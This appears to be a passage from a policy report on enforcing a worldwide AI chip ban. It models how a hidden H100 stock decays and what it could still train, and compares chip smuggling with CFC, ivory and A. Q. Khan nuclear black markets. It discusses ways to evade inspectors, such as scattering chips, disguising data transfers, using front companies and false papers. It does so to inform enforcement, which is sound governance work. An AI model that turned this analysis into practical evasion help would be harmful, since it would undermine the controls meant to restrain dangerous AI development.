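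The order books of the two Shenzhen repair firms suggest that restricted products can be used without Nvidia's support, although Nvidia calls this "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". At full capacity, the two firms could repair 8,400 chips a year between them. If a secret stock of 100,000 chips had nine faults a year per hundred chips, it would need about 9,000 repairs a year, so a government could probably keep most of the chips running with two or three such workshops.

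Repairers' best source of parts would be other broken chips, and they would eventually run short. They would also be unable to fix some faults. High-bandwidth memory is much harder to replace than the separate memory chips on a gaming card because it sits in the same package as the processor.

Operators can also prevent some failures. On Titan, GPUs failed more often when they were far from the cool air or did more work. A project with plenty of time could run its chips more slowly and cool them well, though good cooling uses electricity that inspectors might notice.

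### How quickly would a hidden stock shrink?

If a stock loses the same fraction of its working chips every year, the number left is:

**N(t) = N0 × (1 − f)^t**

Here N0 is the number of chips at the start, f is the fraction lost each year and t is the number of years. For 100,000 chips, which is within the range that a government might hide, the formula gives:

| Yearly loss | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years | Basis for the rate |
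|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 95,000 | 90,000 | Slightly above Delta's replacement rate for H100s |
| 9 percent | 62,000 | 39,000 | Treats every GPU or memory interruption in the Llama 3 run as a dead chip |
| 13 percent | 50,000 | 25,000 | Half of all chips break within five years |
| 20 percent | 33,000 | 11,000 | Close to IBM's lower figure, with no repairs |

A failure rate between 1 and 9 percent seems most likely for a government with competent technicians. The ten-year figures are less reliable than the five-year ones because the formula assumes that old chips fail no more often than new ones. Titan's failures clustered around certain ages, and a hidden fault like Titan's corroding resistors could disable much of a stock within a year or two.

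A project could keep some chips as spares. Suppose it has 100,000 chips, runs half, and stores the rest. If 9 percent of the running chips fail each year, it needs 4,500 replacements a year, so it can keep 50,000 running for about 11 years. If it ran all 100,000 from the start, it would have fewer than 50,000 after seven and a half years. Keeping spares lets a project save some of the chips' work for later, when it may have better algorithms, but doesn't increase the total work they can do before they fail.

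This assumes that chips don't deteriorate in storage, and there is little evidence either way. Stored chips wouldn't be exposed to the heat and heavy use that shortened chips' lives on Titan. But corrosion can continue in a switched-off server, so the owner would need clean, dry air and would be wise to test some of the chips occasionally.

### What could the surviving chips train?

An H100 rarely reaches its full speed, because it spends part of any training run waiting for data. Suppose it achieves 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 percent of its maximum. The length of a training run is then:

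**time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10^14 per second)**

A run of 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI agreement's ceiling, takes about 29,000 chip-days. The table also shows a run a hundred times larger, to stand for a frontier model:

| Working H100s | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | About 500 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 11,000 | 2.6 days | Almost 9 months |
| 39,000 | 18 hours | 2.5 months |
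| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |

A stock of 100,000 chips would therefore remain dangerous for a long time. If it shrank by 20 percent a year, the 11,000 chips left after ten years could still finish a run at the ceiling in under three days. The larger run would take most of a year, and a patient government might accept that wait.

An ageing cluster would probably be somewhat slower than these times suggest, because its fastest chips have to wait for its slowest. Lablup cites a study of clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs, in which slow components affected 59 percent of large training jobs and delayed them by about a third on average. A secret project using a mix of old, repaired and smuggled chips would have this problem more often.

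Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, notes that a frontier model might need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. The best openly available models take up about a terabyte, so sixteen H100s, with 1.28 terabytes of memory in total, could hold one copy. By that measure, 100,000 chips could run more than 6,000 copies at once. A chip ban would do little to stop people from running existing models, at least until most of the chips had failed.

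### Why are scattered chips worth less?

If someone hid 1,000 chips in 63 rooms to avoid inspectors, they would have a much worse computer than if the chips were all in one room. During training, each chip works on its own share of the data, and then the chips have to combine their results before the next step. In Lablup's cluster, each eight-chip server could exchange 3.2 trillion bits a second with the others, fast enough to send a terabyte in 2.5 seconds. Over an ordinary one-gigabit-a-second internet connection, that would take more than two hours, and the chips would be idle for most of that time.

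Methods such as DiLoCo aim to reduce this waiting by having each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. If they did this once a day, a two-hour transfer would waste less than a tenth of the time. But the model may improve less from the same number of operations, because the sites spend most of the day working from different versions of it. Each site also needs enough memory to train its copy, which takes several times as much as running it.

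*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the record for training across separate sites at 0.1 percent of frontier scale. If a frontier run takes 10^26 FLOP, that record is 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the MIRI agreement's ceiling. In principle, 63 sets of 16 chips, each small enough to stay outside the declared facilities, could together reach the ceiling in a month, or in four months if distance made them only a quarter as efficient.

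Barnett suggests that governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or reduce the number of chips allowed in each, though a lower chip limit would force inspectors to look in many more places. Barnett also suggests that internet providers could watch for suspicious patterns of data transfer, but a competent adversary might disguise them.

### Would better algorithms outpace the failures?

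Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. The width of that range shows how hard it is to measure. Call the yearly factor *g*. The useful capacity of a stock, in terms of what the same chips could do at the start, is then:

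**useful capacity = N0 × [(1 − f) × g]^t**

Capacity grows whenever (1 − f) × g is greater than 1. If 9 percent of chips are lost each year, algorithms have to improve by only about 10 percent a year to offset the loss. If 20 percent are lost, they have to improve by 25 percent. Even Barnett's lowest estimate is far above 25 percent. If algorithms improved threefold every year for five years, a stock that lost 20 percent of its chips each year would end up with about 80 times its original capacity.

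Progress at that rate would eventually make the number of hidden chips almost irrelevant. After about eight years of threefold annual improvement, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need 16 for the same length of time. At the top of Barnett's range, that reduction would take just over two years. Barnett warns that governments probably couldn't control AI through hardware at all if one consumer GPU were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

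Such rates probably wouldn't continue under a strict ban. The estimates come from a period when many researchers could publish openly and test their ideas on a rapidly growing supply of chips. A secret project would have fewer scientists, and its experiments would use chip time that it also needed for training. One commenter on *AI 2040* feared a 10- to 100-fold gain from a secret project. Over ten years, even that would mean improving by only 26 to 58 percent a year, much less than Barnett's lowest estimate.

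Here is what a stock of 100,000 chips would be worth after ten years at these slower rates, in terms of chips with today's algorithms:

| Improvement in algorithms over ten years | 9 percent of chips lost a year | 20 percent of chips lost a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39,000 | 11,000 |
| 10 times | 390,000 | 107,000 |
| 100 times | 3.9 million | 1.1 million |

The stock becomes much less useful only if research almost stops. A tenfold improvement over ten years would roughly make up for even the 20 percent annual loss. Governments that relied on chips wearing out would therefore have to restrict research too, and Barnett thinks some restrictions of this kind would be necessary to restrain AI for more than a few months. Governments could track leading researchers and interview them regularly. Few people can currently advance the frontier, so a government might struggle to recruit them into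 a secret programme without anyone noticing. But researchers could move to countries that refused to cooperate, and governments might not let foreign inspectors into classified laboratories.

Barnett also rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, and a failure to track existing hardware as difficult. A secret project would start with everything researchers had published before the ban. It might not need many human scientists if AI systems could do the research. At 16 chips per copy, the 11,000 chips left after ten years of heavy losses could run almost 700 copies of an AI researcher.

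## What happened to black markets when other goods were banned worldwide?

Governments have never banned a computer chip worldwide, but they have banned or tightly restricted other goods, and three of these cases bear on AI chips. Rich countries stopped making CFCs, gases that damage the ozone layer, before the rest of the world did. Most countries agreed to stop trading ivory across borders, but large legal stocks remained. Nuclear material is among the most closely guarded goods, yet several governments bought equipment for making it.

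### CFCs while some countries still made them

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once the usual gases in refrigerators, air conditioners and insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, gave developing countries about ten years longer than rich countries to stop using CFCs. According to *Crime and Crime Again* (2023), a history of the illegal trade by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, the European Union banned most production in 1995 and the United States in 1996. Developing countries could continue until 2010.

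Smuggling began almost at once. People in rich countries still owned machines that needed refills, and factories in Russia and China were still making the gas. UNODC, the United Nations' crime agency, reports that a kilogram cost $2 from a broker in China and could sell for $15 in the EU or $30 in the United States.

CFC smugglers mostly disguised the gas as lawful goods. The rules allowed trade in recycled CFCs, so some claimed their new gas was recycled, and a few added impurities in case anyone tested it. Others shipped it in cylinders labelled as a legal replacement, or declared that it was only passing through on its way to Latin America. One Florida shipping company brought in more than 3,000 tonnes with papers falsely showing that the gas had left the country.

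A Belgian customer exposed a large European smuggling ring in 1997 after noticing Chinese markings on its gas cylinders. Tests showed the gas was too pure to have been recycled. A full ban on AI chips would leave no honest customers to report a suspicious delivery.

Estimates of the size of the trade vary. The Environmental Investigation Agency's earlier report, *Unfinished Business* (2001), gives 20,000 tonnes a year for the mid-1990s. UNODC gives up to 38,000 tonnes, equal to a fifth of the legal trade. For Europe alone, Down To Earth's *It comes and it goes* reports about 8,000 tonnes in 1995 and 6,500 in 1996. Analysts reached those two figures by subtracting the legal supply (permitted production, stockpiles and recycled gas) from the amount customers bought. This method relied on one company's view of the market, but it avoided guessing what share of smuggling the police detect, which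 is the weakest step in Epoch AI's diversion count for chips.

### What changed when China stopped production

Developing countries began to limit CFCs in 1999, and smugglers soon started supplying those countries too. By 2006 smuggling into the United States and Europe had declined, but up to 14,000 tonnes a year was entering developing countries, according to a UN estimate that UNODC cites. Most of it came from China, which had made 55,000 tonnes of CFCs in 1998.

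China then agreed to close its plants three years early in return for money from the treaty's fund. Only one plant stayed open, making about 550 tonnes a year. UNODC considers this the main reason smuggling fell afterwards.

The timing supports the claim that a black market shrinks when lawful production ends, but part of the decline came earlier and had other causes. While Chinese factories were still running, the EU banned most sales and uses of CFCs, and American prosecutors secured 119 convictions or guilty pleas between 1998 and mid-2003. Demand also fell as old refrigerators wore out and people replaced them with ones that used other gases. Under a full ban, however, buyers of AI chips would have no equally good lawful substitute.

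The gases that replaced CFCs were also smuggled. Rich countries had to phase out the first replacements, HCFCs, before developing countries did, and smugglers again moved gas from developing countries to rich ones. In 2015 the EU began to restrict the next replacements, HFCs. The Environmental Investigation Agency reports that by 2018 some prices had reached 6 to 13 times their original level and illegal imports were surging. Factories elsewhere, mainly in China, could still legally make both kinds of gas. Partial bans therefore led to smuggling in all three cases, but the worldwide deadline has passed only for CFCs.

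Customs officers kept finding CFCs after that deadline, which puzzled UNODC's analysts. They suggested that traders had stockpiled the gas before production ended, or that secret plants were still making it. Authorities in China had already found and dismantled several such plants.

### Secret CFC factories

Manufacturers used CFC-11 to make insulating foam. After 2010, emissions should have come only from old foam and equipment and fallen every year. Instead, they began to rise in 2013. Scientists announced this in May 2018, after measuring the gas at remote stations around the world.

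*Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021) puts average emissions in 2014–2016 at about 13,000 tonnes a year above the 2002–2012 average. Researchers used stations in South Korea and Japan, downwind of China, to trace the gas. Emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mainly around Shandong and Hebei, according to Nature Asia. That is roughly 60 percent of the global increase, though the share could be anywhere from 20 to 100 percent. Few other regions have stations that could show where the rest came from.

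The Environmental Investigation Agency interviewed 21 Chinese foam companies, and 18 confirmed that they used CFC-11. Environmental officials in Shandong had warned in 2016, two years before the atmospheric results came out, that the foam industry was still using a large volume of illegally made gas.

The secret factories operated on a scale comparable to CFC smuggling in the mid-1990s, which ran at 20,000 to 38,000 tonnes a year. Chipperfield and colleagues attribute 120,000 to 440,000 tonnes of emissions between 2012 and 2019 to unreported production, an average of 15,000 to 55,000 tonnes a year. The upper figure is doubtful because nobody knows exactly how much gas the old foam should have released. But even the lower figure is close to the smaller smuggling estimate, and it probably understates production because some of the new gas is likely still trapped in foam.

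China responded with a nationwide crackdown. Global CFC-11 emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes in 2019, a quarter of the previous year's total. Eastern China emitted about 5,000 tonnes that year, less than the 7,200 a year it emitted before the rise, according to *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (2021). The illegal production ran for about five years before scientists reported it publicly, and largely stopped within about a year of that. *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds evidence that the country has also phased out CFC-12, a related gas.

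The Montreal Protocol has phased out more than 99 percent of ozone-depleting substances, but its enforcement still has gaps. The Ozone Secretariat reports that in November 2026 the treaty's members discussed new monitoring stations and stronger measures against illegal trade but could not agree on either.

Secret production should be a much smaller problem for AI chips than for CFC-11, because a modest chemical plant can make CFC-11, while a frontier chip needs a very large fab and several rare suppliers. But secret chip production would be harder to detect from a distance. CFC-11 escapes into the air and drifts to measuring stations in other countries, whereas a hidden production line inside a licensed fab or a warehouse full of old chips gives off nothing comparable.

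Buyers also need to restock CFC-11 more often than chips. A foam company uses up its CFC-11 and has to order again, so its supplier has to keep taking risks. Someone who buys 10,000 smuggled chips can use most of them for years without contacting the smuggler again.

### Ivory: a ban that left lawful stocks

In 1989 the members of CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, voted to ban international commercial trade in African elephant ivory. The ban did not cover domestic sales, so shops in China and Japan could still sell ivory. Customers could not easily tell an old tusk from a newly poached one.

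African governments also kept collecting tusks from elephants that had died naturally. They could not sell these abroad, so the tusks piled up in state warehouses. Save the Elephants' *Researchers Suggest 'Legalization Trial' Escalates Elephant Poaching* gives the two main arguments for selling some of this stock: the money would reward countries that had protected their herds, and a large supply of legal ivory would lower the price and put poachers out of business.

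CITES allowed a sale of ivory to Japan in 1999 and a larger one to China and Japan in 2008. Botswana, Namibia, South Africa and Zimbabwe supplied the second sale, which came to 108 tonnes according to Princeton University's *After legal-ivory experiment, black markets thrive from greater demand, less risk* (2016).

*Does Legalization Reduce Black Market Activity?* (Hsiang and Sekar, 2016) tested whether the 2008 legal ivory sale had reduced poaching. It used counts of dead elephants from sites across Africa and Asia, where field staff record whether poachers killed each animal. Poachers rarely hide the carcasses, Hsiang explains in Save the Elephants' *Legal ivory sale drove dramatic increase in elephant poaching, study shows*. The counts are therefore unusually good evidence of an illegal trade.

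The share of elephants that poachers had killed jumped after a legal ivory sale. NBER's *Did a Legal Ivory Sale Increase Smuggling and Poaching?* (2016), a summary of Hsiang and Sekar's research, puts the increase in illegal ivory production at 66 percent. Seizures of ivory leaving African countries rose from 4.8 to 8.4 per country per year. Hsiang and Sekar think the sale made ivory more acceptable to new customers and made it easier for smugglers to pass off poached ivory as legal.

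This analysis could be wrong if something else, such as rising incomes in China, increased poaching at the same time. Hsiang and Sekar checked for this and found no matching jump in Chinese purchases of other precious materials or in the poaching of other species. The jump in elephant poaching might also have come from how they handled the data. The statisticians Fiona Underwood and Robert Burn objected that it depended heavily on how one averages sites with many carcasses and sites with few.

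Economic theory doesn't settle the dispute. As the World Bank notes, legal ivory could replace poached ivory and lower its price, or it could give smugglers cover and attract new buyers. The 2008 sale was a single event, so the evidence that it increased poaching is suggestive but not conclusive. The evidence that it reduced poaching is even weaker, since poaching stayed high for years afterwards.

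China closed its domestic ivory market at the end of 2017. The researchers Lucy Vigne and Esmond Martin found that the price of raw ivory there fell from about $2,100 a kilogram in early 2014 to about $730 in early 2017. The price fell before the closure but after the government had begun to signal it. A campaign against corruption and a slower economy probably contributed too, because people had often given ivory as an expensive gift.

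The fall in price suggests that the expected closure mainly reduced demand, since the price should have risen if it had mainly reduced supply. Dealers had less reason to buy ivory they would soon be unable to sell openly. The price record is weak evidence about the effects of a chip ban, because someone who wants smuggled chips to train a model does not need to resell or display them.

Ivory is more relevant to what governments should do with old chips. If they auctioned confiscated chips, or let data centres sell their spare ones, smugglers could pass off their own chips as legal. Inspectors would have one advantage over ivory inspectors, because they could check a chip's serial number and secret key against a register. An ivory carving has neither, and establishing its age or origin takes a laboratory.

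Ivory and chips also differ greatly in how they are produced. Anyone who can kill an elephant can supply new ivory, so closing legal shops can never end production. A chip ban would not have to deal with thousands of small producers in remote places.

### Nuclear material

The rules on nuclear material are closer to monitoring than to a full ban, because power stations and laboratories may hold it under inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps a database of cases in which nuclear or other radioactive material went missing, was found where it should not have been, or was offered for illegal sale. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025. Of these, 359 (about 8 percent) probably involved trafficking or malicious use, 3,147 probably did not, and the intent is unclear in the other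 1,120.

Most incidents do not involve anything that could go into a bomb. The IAEA says only 14 percent of those since 1993 involved nuclear material of any kind. By 2019 the trafficking cases included 12 with enriched uranium and two with plutonium, according to Power Technology's *IAEA reports 189 nuclear and radioactive material incidents in 2019*. Most seizures of weapons-usable material have involved grams, and the last to involve kilograms was in 1994. By the IAEA's rule of thumb, a first bomb takes about 25 kilograms of uranium-235 or 8 kilograms of plutonium.

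States report to the database voluntarily, and nobody knows how many sales went undetected. Still, after more than thirty years, nobody is known to have built a nuclear bomb from material bought on the black market. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the IAEA says confirmed trafficking remains rare and mostly opportunistic.

The thefts are more worrying for anyone who plans to collect the world's AI chips. Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) counts 730 thefts and attempted thefts since 1993. More than half happened during authorised transport, and the share rose to nearly 70 percent in the past decade. Many of the thieves probably wanted the vehicle or did not know what was in it. But Krueger's plan to remove every AI chip would require transporting millions of valuable chips, and anyone who stole them would know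 what they were taking.

Small losses matter less for chips than for plutonium, because eight kilograms of plutonium might be enough for a bomb, but eight chips are almost useless for training a large model. A chip register could therefore tolerate small errors that would alarm a nuclear inspector, as long as nobody gathered the missing chips in one place.

### How A. Q. Khan supplied governments

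Nobody was selling enough material for a bomb, so some governments bought machinery to make their own. Their supplier was Abdul Qadeer Khan, the scientist who had developed Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme. Enrichment concentrates the type of uranium a bomb needs, usually by spinning uranium gas in thousands of fast centrifuges.

Khan had first built a group of foreign suppliers for Pakistan itself, and other governments knew about this by the late 1970s. The United States failed to persuade Pakistan to accept inspections at its enrichment plant, and cut off economic and military aid in April 1979. Pakistan continued, and Khan later claimed the plant was producing weapon-grade uranium by 1982, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. His network then offered centrifuges, entire enrichment plants and a weapon design to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

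The network operated for almost two decades on three continents and got round both national and international export controls, according to the Rising Powers Initiative. RUSI's *The nuclear black market* describes front companies, false certificates and shipments through several countries, all methods that would be familiar to a chip smuggler. Many of the parts also had ordinary industrial uses, so some manufacturers may not have known that they were helping to build centrifuges.

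RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* explains that Iran and North Korea mostly received second-hand Pakistani centrifuges and selected technology, but Libya wanted a complete programme. Libya ordered 10,000 centrifuges of a more advanced type. Workshops in Europe and Southeast Asia made many of the components, according to Dawn's *Khan network supplied N-parts made in Europe, Southeast Asia*. In October 2003, American and European authorities intercepted a shipment on the vessel BBC China. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December, and Khan confessed early the next year.

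The IAEA called Khan's nuclear deals the most serious case of their kind, according to RFE/RL (2004). Laufer (2005), who compiled a chronology of the deals, warns that their full extent is unknown and that Khan may have had other customers.

Buying enrichment equipment did not guarantee a working plant. Libya spent heavily and still had none when it gave up its program, while Iran and North Korea, which had more engineers of their own, built large ones. This fits the argument that a country could not copy TSMC just by getting its machines and documents.

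A chip version of Khan's network would also find it much harder to get parts. Ordinary workshops can make many centrifuge components from drawings, but they couldn't make the optics for an EUV machine. The network could more easily get spare parts for older DUV machines, which chipmakers use all over the world. The comparison is less reassuring for finished chips, which the network could also trade. A government could plug these in and start training a model within months, while one that bought centrifuges still needed uranium, trained staff and years of work before it had a bomb.

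Second-hand chips could also supply a black market. Khan had old centrifuges to sell because Pakistan was replacing them with better ones. Countries with working chip factories could likewise replace their old chips and sell them. Under a full ban, a government with a hidden stock could not replace what it sold, so it would probably demand a very high price or refuse to sell.

### How closely do these goods resemble AI chips?

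| | CFCs | Ivory | Nuclear material and equipment | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long does the stock last? | Refrigerant leaks away over years; foam holds gas for decades | Centuries | Material lasts far longer than any ban; centrifuges wear out | Probably more than five years of use, with repairs |
| How hard is production? | Easy for a small chemical plant | Easy for anyone who can kill an elephant | Hard, though workshops can make many parts | Extremely hard for the best chips, less so for older designs |
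| How many producers are there? | About ten large companies in China, plus secret plants | Thousands of poachers | A small number of states | A few companies with advanced fabs |
| Can outsiders detect use? | Yes, from the air, after some delay | In shops, but rarely in homes | Often, from buildings, traces of uranium or a test explosion | In large data centres, but rarely in small rooms |

AI chips are a better candidate for a production ban than any of these goods, because so few companies can make them. CFC smuggling shrank after one country closed its plants, even though a small factory could make the gas. The rise of secret CFC-11 production is a reason to keep inspecting chip plants long after AI chip production ends, especially any that still make phone processors.

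Old stocks could cause more trouble with chips than they did with CFCs, because chips are worth more for their size. UNODC estimates that a shipping container of smuggled CFCs could yield a profit of $250,000. In the Keelung case, one eight-chip server, which a thief could fit in the back of a car, brought in about $290,000, although that figure is revenue, not profit. The ivory record adds a reason to ban all trade in old chips, including occasional official sales. The evidence from 2008 is disputed, so the stronger reason for such a ban is that smugglers can easily use a lawful trade as cover, as CFC and chip smugglers have both done repeatedly.

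Government buyers are the hardest to stop this way. Khan's nuclear network had only three confirmed customers, so very few countries may try to buy banned chips. But those customers could pay for years of failed deliveries, and Pakistan had already shown that a determined government might accept the loss of American aid. Police and customs officers can keep a large AI project from getting enough chips without stopping every small dealer, but one well-funded government could buy from many dealers and put all the chips in one building.
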